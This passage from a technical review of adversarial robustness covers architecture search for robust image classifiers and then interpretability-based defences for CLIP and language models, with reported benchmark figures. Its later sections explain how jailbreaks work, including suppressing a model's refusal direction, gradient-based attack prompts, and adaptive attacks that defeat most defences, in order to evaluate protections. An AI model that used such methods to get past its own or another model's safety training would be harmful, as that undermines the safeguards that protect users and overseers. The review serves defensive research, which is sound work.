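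Mok and colleagues also tried attacking the supernet directly during the search, but the resulting networks did worse, with 46% to 49% robust accuracy. They had at most 3.0 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for AdvRush's, so their smaller size may explain part of the difference.

### A Lipschitz bound in RACL

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any change to its input. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, derived an upper bound on it from the weights that a DARTS-style search adjusts:

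$$\lambda \le C \prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o$$

Here $k$ runs over the cells and $j$ over the nodes in a cell. $\beta^{(i,j)}$ weights the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$ weights operation $o$ on that connection, and $\lambda_o$ is the largest factor by which the operation can stretch a change in its input. A plain copy and max pooling both have a $\lambda_o$ of 1, and a missing connection has a $\lambda_o$ of 0. Average pooling that halves the grid has a $\lambda_o$ of about 0.71, so replacing max pooling with it lowers the bound. Zheng and colleagues made the same switch after their diagnosis. For a convolution, $\lambda_o$ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

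The search method, RACL, treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as random and requires the bound to stay below a limit with a chosen probability. With a probability of 0.9, the resulting network had 53.29% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Accuracy was 48.12% when the researchers applied the limit without the probability requirement. A tenfold weaker setting for enforcing the limit gave 45.54%, and a tenfold stronger one gave 51.23%. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on both the constraint and its tuning.

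Minjing Dong and colleagues did not report how well the bound itself predicts robust accuracy across networks, and it may predict it poorly for two reasons. First, the bound describes the worst case, in which every node stretches the perturbation as much as it can. With 30 nodes that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 190,000, even if no real perturbation grows nearly that much. Second, the search computes the bound from the supernet's convolution weights, but the final network is trained from scratch and does not use those weights.

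### Retraining the networks under one set of rules

Mok and colleagues gave seven architectures the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from the supplement, where they repeated the experiment with a different weight decay.

| Network | Chosen by | Parameters | AutoAttack | PGD-20 | PGD-20, other weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | hand | 11.2M | 43.22% | 45.86% | 47.06% |
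| DenseNet-121 | hand | 7.0M | 47.46% | 50.49% | 51.15% |
| DARTS | search for accuracy | 3.3M | 46.79% | 50.45% | 53.14% |
| PDARTS | search for accuracy | 3.4M | 48.52% | 51.32% | 50.07% |
| RobNet-free | search for robustness | 5.6M | 48.56% | 52.09% | 50.38% |
| RACL | search for robustness | 3.6M | 47.64% | 50.62% | 52.75% |
| AdvRush | search for robustness | 4.2M | 50.05% | 53.07% | 54.61% |

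AdvRush comes first in every column, in tests run by its own designers, Mok and colleagues. The other two searches for robustness look much weaker in these tests than in their original papers. Under 100 steps of PGD, RobNet-free beat DenseNet-121 by 5.1 points in Guo and colleagues' tests but by 1.2 points in Mok and colleagues'. RACL's lead over DARTS under PGD-20 fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. Under AutoAttack, PDARTS, whose search did not optimize for robustness, matched RobNet-free and beat RACL.

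Changing the weight decay moves DARTS from sixth place to second and drops PDARTS and RobNet-free below DenseNet-121. Training details can therefore matter as much as the choice between these architectures, so a comparison is only meaningful if every network is trained the same way. RACL's original comparison probably did not train every network the same way, because its figures for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and two RobNets match Guo and colleagues' to the last digit.

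The networks in the table differ in size, but the searched ones still do well with fewer parameters than the hand-designed ones. To match sizes, a researcher can repeat a searched cell more often or give it more channels, as *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does for AdvRush and RACL. Guo and colleagues enlarged RobNet-large in this way to 33.4 million parameters. The enlarged network had 50.26% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 46.90% for a WideResNet-28-10 with 36.5 million parameters and the same kind of training.

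### Evolution with ordinary training

Some researchers want an architecture that resists attacks without adversarial training. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) started with 25 random CIFAR-10 networks, changed their layers and connections at random, and kept changes that raised the sum of clean accuracy and accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. These examples came from attacks on four other networks. About three-fifths of these attacks limited the number of changed pixels, and the rest limited the change to each pixel value. The limits ranged from 1 to 10 in both cases.

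The evolved network misclassified 18% of clean test images and 42% of the stored examples. Two existing search methods, adapted to use the same score, found networks that misclassified 75% and 82% of those examples. Kotyan and Vargas concluded that the evolved network rivals adversarially trained networks in robustness. But they never computed attacks against the evolved network itself, and perturbations computed on one network often fail on another. The stored examples had also guided the search, so they were not an independent test.

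Directly attacking undefended networks has a different problem, which is that the attack may fail. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared searched and hand-designed networks after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best searched network led by more than 12 points under the one-step attack FGSM. Under ten steps of PGD, the hand-designed networks kept 20% to 26% accuracy and the searched ones only 3% to 11%. However, a working attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. For an undefended ResNet-18 under ten-step PGD at the same budget, Devaguptapu and colleagues measured 24.27% accuracy, while Minjing Dong and colleagues measured 0.00%. The ranking may therefore reflect where the attack failed rather than which architecture is robust.

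Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, knew that a strong attack would reduce every undefended candidate to almost zero and leave nothing to select for. They therefore used FGSM at 8/255. Their score combines clean accuracy $C$ with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2 A}$$

They set $\beta$ to 4, which favours clean accuracy. For the best network they found, ten more points of $C$ would raise the score by about 0.08, and ten more points of $A$ by about 0.03. They ran the search five times, with 400 evaluations per run and 10 to 30 minutes of training per candidate. The search started from NSGA-Net, an architecture from an earlier evolutionary search.

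The table compares the best evolved network with NSGA-Net after longer training. Its figures are shares of all test images. The last row is based on only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, FGSM at 8/255 | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary, PGD-20 at 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial, two attacks at ℓ2 0.5 | 51.6% | 59.7% |

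The search improved the score it optimized, but the gain disappeared under PGD. After adversarial training, the evolved network was six points less robust than the one it evolved from, under attacks with the same budget and norm as in the search. The 40% in the paper's abstract covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better, because NERO-Net has eight times as many parameters. They may be right, and the better ℓ2 result also needs explaining. But here, resistance to FGSM after ordinary training did not predict robustness after adversarial training.

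### Rules for width, depth and blocks

Researchers can also change one part of an architecture at a time and adversarially train every version. This takes more compute per network than a proxy does, but it measures robustness directly.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They trained networks with every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, 125 in total, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under this attack differed by up to six points. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of WideResNet-34-10, which ranked 45th.

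Narrowing the last stage to two-fifths of its width worked about as well, with roughly 54% robust accuracy and only 17 million parameters. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust. Hanxun Huang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which extra layers and channels raise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant but also add capacity, which adversarial training needs, especially early in the network. The bound alone can't explain why the last stage is different, since removing early blocks also lowers the bound.

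*RobArch* (2023) finds a similar pattern in four-stage variants of ResNet-50. The best arrangement had stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, so the last stage was again very short. However, combining the three width settings that had worked best separately made the network less robust.

A different group, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. One series changed the residual block while keeping network size and computation nearly constant. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. From the third row onward, each row adds a change to the network in the row above.

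| Block | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267M | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck (fewer channels in the middle) | 265M | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| Parallel convolutions | 265M | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| Hierarchical convolutions | 262M | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| Channel reweighting with a bypass | 270M | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |

The last change is relevant to defences that mask or reweight channels. Squeeze-and-excitation is a standard module that multiplies each channel by a learned factor. It usually improves clean accuracy, but it reduced robustness under adversarial training. It improved robustness only after the researchers added a connection that carries the original channels around the module. They suspect that the standard version suppresses or amplifies some channels too much.

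Smooth alternatives to ReLU, a common activation function, helped less consistently, improving results in some training settings and datasets but not others. Their success depended on not applying weight decay to certain parameters of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. Shihua Huang and colleagues kept both ReLU and batch normalisation in their final design. Haotao Wang and colleagues took the opposite view of batch normalisation in their 2022 paper *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*.

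Shihua Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation, and that the best ratio of depth to width was 7:3. They attribute about three points of robust accuracy to their new block and about two to their scaling rule. Their best network reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra training images, and it had about half as many parameters as comparable WideResNets. These gains are more convincing than those of most searches because they come from many repeated runs, but extra training images have improved robustness more.

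### Datasets of scored architectures

In 2023, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper published a table of architectures and their robust accuracies, which lets anyone test a proxy without training a network. They built it by attacking the trained networks in NAS-Bench-201, an existing collection that covers every network in a small search space. Valentim and colleagues point out that the table is only useful for that search space, which has a fixed list of operations. The networks also had ordinary training, so their ranking may not carry over to adversarial training, just as NERO-Net's ranking did not. NAS-RobBench-201 addresses this by providing results for adversarially trained networks from the same search space.

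### Searching with knowledge of features

None of these searches used knowledge of what particular features represent. AdvRush scores the loss surface and RACL scores operations. RobNets' flow matrix comes from hidden representations but treats all channels alike. Kotyan and Vargas looked for the cause of their network's apparent robustness and pointed to layers that project the representation into more dimensions, but they offered this explanation after the search and didn't test it by removing those layers. Their Raw Zero-Shot scores, which measure how a network responds to an unseen class, could also guide a search, but the evidence for them comes from comparing classes within a network, not architectures.

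Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, come closer by letting a representation decide where a network should grow. They start adversarial training with a ResNet-18 whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width. At intervals, they collect each block's output on attacked images and calculate the singular values, which show how strongly the outputs vary along each direction. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value's share of their sum and $d_l$ is the internal width of block $l$, the score is

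$$u_l = \frac{r_l}{d_l}, \qquad r_l = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank $r_l$ is roughly the number of directions that the block's output uses. A block with an effective rank of 20 and a width of 64 scores 0.31, while one with a rank of 60 and a width of 256 scores 0.23. The first block would grow because it seems to use a larger share of its width.

On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, ordinary adversarial training of the full network gave 51.70% accuracy. Adding a method that smooths the loss with respect to the weights raised this to 56.05%. Also growing the blocks in a fixed order gave 56.52%, and growing them by score instead gave 56.94%. The score added only 0.4 points, which could be variation between training runs. However, the resulting network had 21% fewer parameters than a standard ResNet-18 and used nearly the same computation.

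Effective rank is still a proxy, because it counts directions without showing whether they carry robust features, fragile ones or noise. The difference could matter most in the last stage. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can multiply the effective number of features in a ResNet-18's deepest layers, while Hanxun Huang and colleagues found that networks become more robust when those layers are smaller. A researcher could check whether the features lost from a smaller last stage are the ones an attacker can most easily change. If they are, a search could penalise those features directly instead of shrinking the whole stage.

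## Defences from internal analysis of image-text and language models

Researchers can adversarially train many small CIFAR-10 classifiers, but training a large pretrained model even once takes a lot of compute. Adversarial training takes the most compute for language models, which read text as tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker can swap tokens but cannot shift them by a small amount, so each search for an effective attack takes many trials. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, counted 2,566 forward passes through the model for one form of adversarial training, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. If an attack works through an identifiable part of the model, repairing that part may take much less compute than adversarial training.

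### Attacks without a pixel budget

Most of the attacks in this section differ from the bounded pixel changes discussed so far. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object or a picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows an image of a cat with "Goose" written across it, which CLIP labels a goose. The writing is visible and can change some pixels completely, so there is no ε to report. Researchers instead measure accuracy on fixed collections of images with misleading text.

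An attacker can usually rewrite a language model's whole prompt, and aims to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that their defence would not stop an attack that only changes an image's class label, because no label is harmful in itself. Success against attacks that elicit harmful answers is therefore not evidence of robustness at 8/255.

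### Switching off the heads that read

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Training on captions also teaches the image network to recognise written words in images.

The image network is a vision transformer. Besides the image patches, it processes an extra vector called the class token, which becomes the output. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted sum of the patches' information to the class token.

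Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of CLIP models of several sizes. The accuracy of probes for the object rose gradually with depth. Probes for the written word did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

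$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in M} A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches with text. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the class token itself, 0.3 on the text and 0.1 on other patches, the image contributes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The defence then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all the heads by $T$.
2. Take the highest-ranked head not yet tried and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
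3. Keep the head switched off if this raises accuracy on images with misleading text. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Stop when the next head would bring the total loss of clean accuracy to one percentage point, or after ten restored heads in a row.

The table shows accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives results for a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs any text it finds.

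| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Clean, before and after | Misleading text, before | Misleading text, after | Text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
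| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the attention heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to misleading text. It also improved accuracy on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it to 81.4%.

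A causal test also supported the diagnosis. The attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues forced the selected heads to put more weight on the class token and less on the patches, and more effective when they did the opposite.

Blurring did better than Dyslexify on all five models and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so this much robustness doesn't require knowing the network's internals. Dyslexify's advantage is that it adds no computation when the model is in use, whereas blurring requires running a text detector on every image.

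Dyslexify also makes models worse at reading text, which is a useful ability. On a word-recognition test, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B but only from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H, which suggests that much information about text still reaches ViT-H's output by other routes. The defence also leaves information about text in the patch vectors, which many larger image-text systems use directly.

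Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they considered infeasible because written text gives an attacker no gradient to follow. This is a weak reason, since an attacker can adapt to a defence using only the model's outputs, as Square Attack does. The accuracies in the table therefore apply to one fixed way of adding text and could be lower for text chosen to defeat the defence.

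### Suppressing features instead of heads

An attention head may do more than read text, so editing something smaller than a whole head could do less damage. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the last layer of a small CLIP model. They picked the features that were much more active on images with added text than on the originals, included others with similar directions, and set all 495 to zero.

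The autoencoder raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 (1,000 attacked images), from 63% to 67% on PAINT (110 images), and from 54% to 79% on a set usually called Disentangling. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns an extra token to put before each class name, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets, although the paper describes the autoencoder's results as state-of-the-art. The autoencoder did better only on PAINT, where its one-point lead amounts to about one image. Combining the two methods worked best, with 73%, 67% and 88%.

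Dyslexify's gains on its own smallest model were larger, at 12, 15 and 31 points. But that model was a different version of CLIP and started from lower accuracy on RTA-100 and PAINT, so the comparison doesn't show that heads are a better target than features.

Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a sparse model with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head, and then scored the features in two ways. The first score is the average CLIP similarity among the images that most activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats responds to similar pictures, while a feature for printed words responds to unrelated pictures that have only text in common. A head whose features score low is therefore probably a reading head, and finding it requires no labelled images. The second score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from patches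 with text. This addresses a weakness in Dyslexify's ranking, since a head can attend to text without passing on what the text says.

The table shows averages over five CLIP models.

| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
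| Dyslexify, original results | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by attribution to text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The new methods clearly beat Dyslexify's original results only on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 images. Choosing heads by image similarity also lowered the largest model's clean accuracy by about three points. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.4 points by switching a head off only when its output was unusually large for a text-free image. They call this version "adaptive" because of the switching, not because of attacks adapted to the defence.

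The sparse features may not be necessary either. The researchers switched off each head alone to measure its true effect, then checked how well each score predicted the ranking of heads by that effect. On the smaller of two models, the rank correlation was 0.65 for a simple gradient measure without sparse features, 0.57 for attribution through the features and 0.71 for image similarity. On the larger model, the figures were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40, in the same order. The main benefit of the sparse features is that researchers can use them to find the heads without adding text to any images.

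In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) make a narrower edit to CLIP. They look for the connections that carry the attack between components, and subtract only the part of each component's output that points in the direction associated with the added text.

### Circuit breakers

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses can often still produce the harmful answer once an attack gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore target the internal states that occur while the model writes harmful text, whatever prompt led to them. They fine-tune the model with two losses:

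$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s), \tilde h(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|h(x_r) - \tilde h(x_r)\|_2$$

Here $h$ is a hidden representation in the original model and $\tilde h$ is the corresponding representation in the edited model. The texts $x_s$ contain harmful answers, and the texts $x_r$ are mostly ordinary conversations. The two models start out identical, so the cosine between $h$ and $\tilde h$ is 1. Training pushes it to 0 on harmful text, so that the new representation is at right angles to the old one and later layers can no longer use it to continue the answer. The second loss keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were.

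The tests covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, the change cut Llama-3-8B's compliance rate from 38.1% to 3.8% and Mistral-7B's from 76.7% to 9.8%. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). But its refusal rate on ordinary requests, which the capability benchmarks don't measure, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

A version of Mistral with adversarial training complied 31.7% of the time and scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the standard model. Adversarial training may explain little of this gap, because this version also lacked some of the standard model's other training. When Lei Yu and colleagues applied the same kind of adversarial training to Mistral themselves, the score fell only from 7.02 to 6.97.

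Circuit breakers also reduced an image-text model's compliance with harmful requests by 84% under a PGD attack at 32/255. The pixel changes are bounded, but the attacker is still trying to elicit harmful text rather than a wrong label.

Developers can use the method without knowing the attack in advance, but they must know which kinds of harm to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harmful content at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime protected less against other kinds of harm than training on broad ones. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping it whenever a probe detected a harmful state. On Llama, the better probe cut average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8% over five of the tests, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attacker did not know about the probe, and earlier detectors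 failed once attackers knew about them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later tested twelve language-model defences, including circuit breakers, against stronger adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### Training with the refusal signal removed

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues used on image classifiers, also works on language models. For each example, the method takes several gradient steps to search for a change to the hidden states that would make the language model comply with a harmful request.

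Lei Yu and colleagues replace the search with a direction that they already know to be important. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden states, which one can estimate as the difference between two averages:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

The averages are over harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a harmful request has a value of 5 along this direction, and harmless ones average 1. Resetting the 5 to 1 makes the later layers process the request as harmless, and the model often complies.

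Lei Yu and colleagues found that four different prompt attacks all moved the hidden states roughly this way. Restoring the value to what it was before the attack made all four far less effective, so the shift is part of how the attacks work. To counter this, they remove the direction during part of training while still requiring the model to refuse, so that it learns to recognise harm by other signs. They re-estimate the direction every four steps because it moves as the model changes.

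The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The second column averages the success rates of the four attacks, and the third gives the success rate when the attacker removes the refusal direction inside the model.

| Training | Four prompt attacks | Direction removed | MT-Bench | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.6% | 53.3% | 7.24 | – |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 50.8% | 6.85 | 1 |
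| Adversarial training on prompts | 12.4% | 43.9% | 6.66 | 2,566 |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 9.2% | 36.5% | 6.94 | 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 11 |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 7.8% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 1.5 |

The large lead in the third column is expected because only the last method included training against that intervention. The second column is a fairer test, and the lead there is small. Latent adversarial training did better on two of the four attacks and refusal-feature training on the other two. The model with latent adversarial training was also a finished model from another group, with its own training data. Refusal-feature training has a clearer advantage in that it takes little compute. On Mistral-7B, which was much easier to attack, it cut the average success rate from 71% to 18%, while refusal training alone cut it to 42%.

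The paper also argues that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible change to the hidden states, because this direction did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. Random directions are a weak comparison because most of them have little effect on a network's output, which is also why random noise rarely fools an image classifier. Some of the attacks that still succeeded got the model to answer in another language or in slang, and the requests used to estimate the direction covered neither.

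### Inserting a sparse autoencoder

The methods above act on parts of a model that researchers have linked to a particular behaviour. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead pass all the activations at one layer of a language model through a pretrained sparse autoencoder and give the later layers its reconstruction. The reconstruction loses anything the autoencoder cannot rebuild from a few features, which may include part of what an attack depends on.

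Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. It is unclear whether the 19.05% comes from attacks computed on the undefended model and transferred to the defended one, or from attacks that targeted the model under evaluation, because the paper's captions give both descriptions.

The detailed experiments rely on transferred attacks. On Gemma-2 9B, these attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time when the autoencoder used about 11 features per token, 14.4% with 68 features and 21.2% with 310. Depth mattered even more, with a success rate of 0.9% with the autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35, compared with 77.3% without it. However, early insertion also disturbed the model's normal behaviour. With the autoencoder at layer 5, Gemma gave harmful answers to 12.2% of harmful requests even without an attack. Saiyed and colleagues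 therefore recommend inserting it in the middle layers.

A sparser autoencoder reconstructs the activations less accurately and so changes the model more. Attacks often fail to transfer between different models, so this change alone could produce the same trend without making the model harder to attack directly. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would help separate the two explanations.

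Gradient masking could still explain the results. Saiyed and colleagues argue that it cannot, because gradients pass through the autoencoder, but differentiable defences can also mask gradients. In their measurements, the defence slowed the attacker's search and left it at a higher loss. The search was also unfinished after 500 steps, since extending it to 1,500 steps on the defended LLaMA-3.1-8B raised the resulting prompts' success rate on the undefended model from 24% to 64%. A direct test would measure how often the prompts from the longer search work on the defended model.
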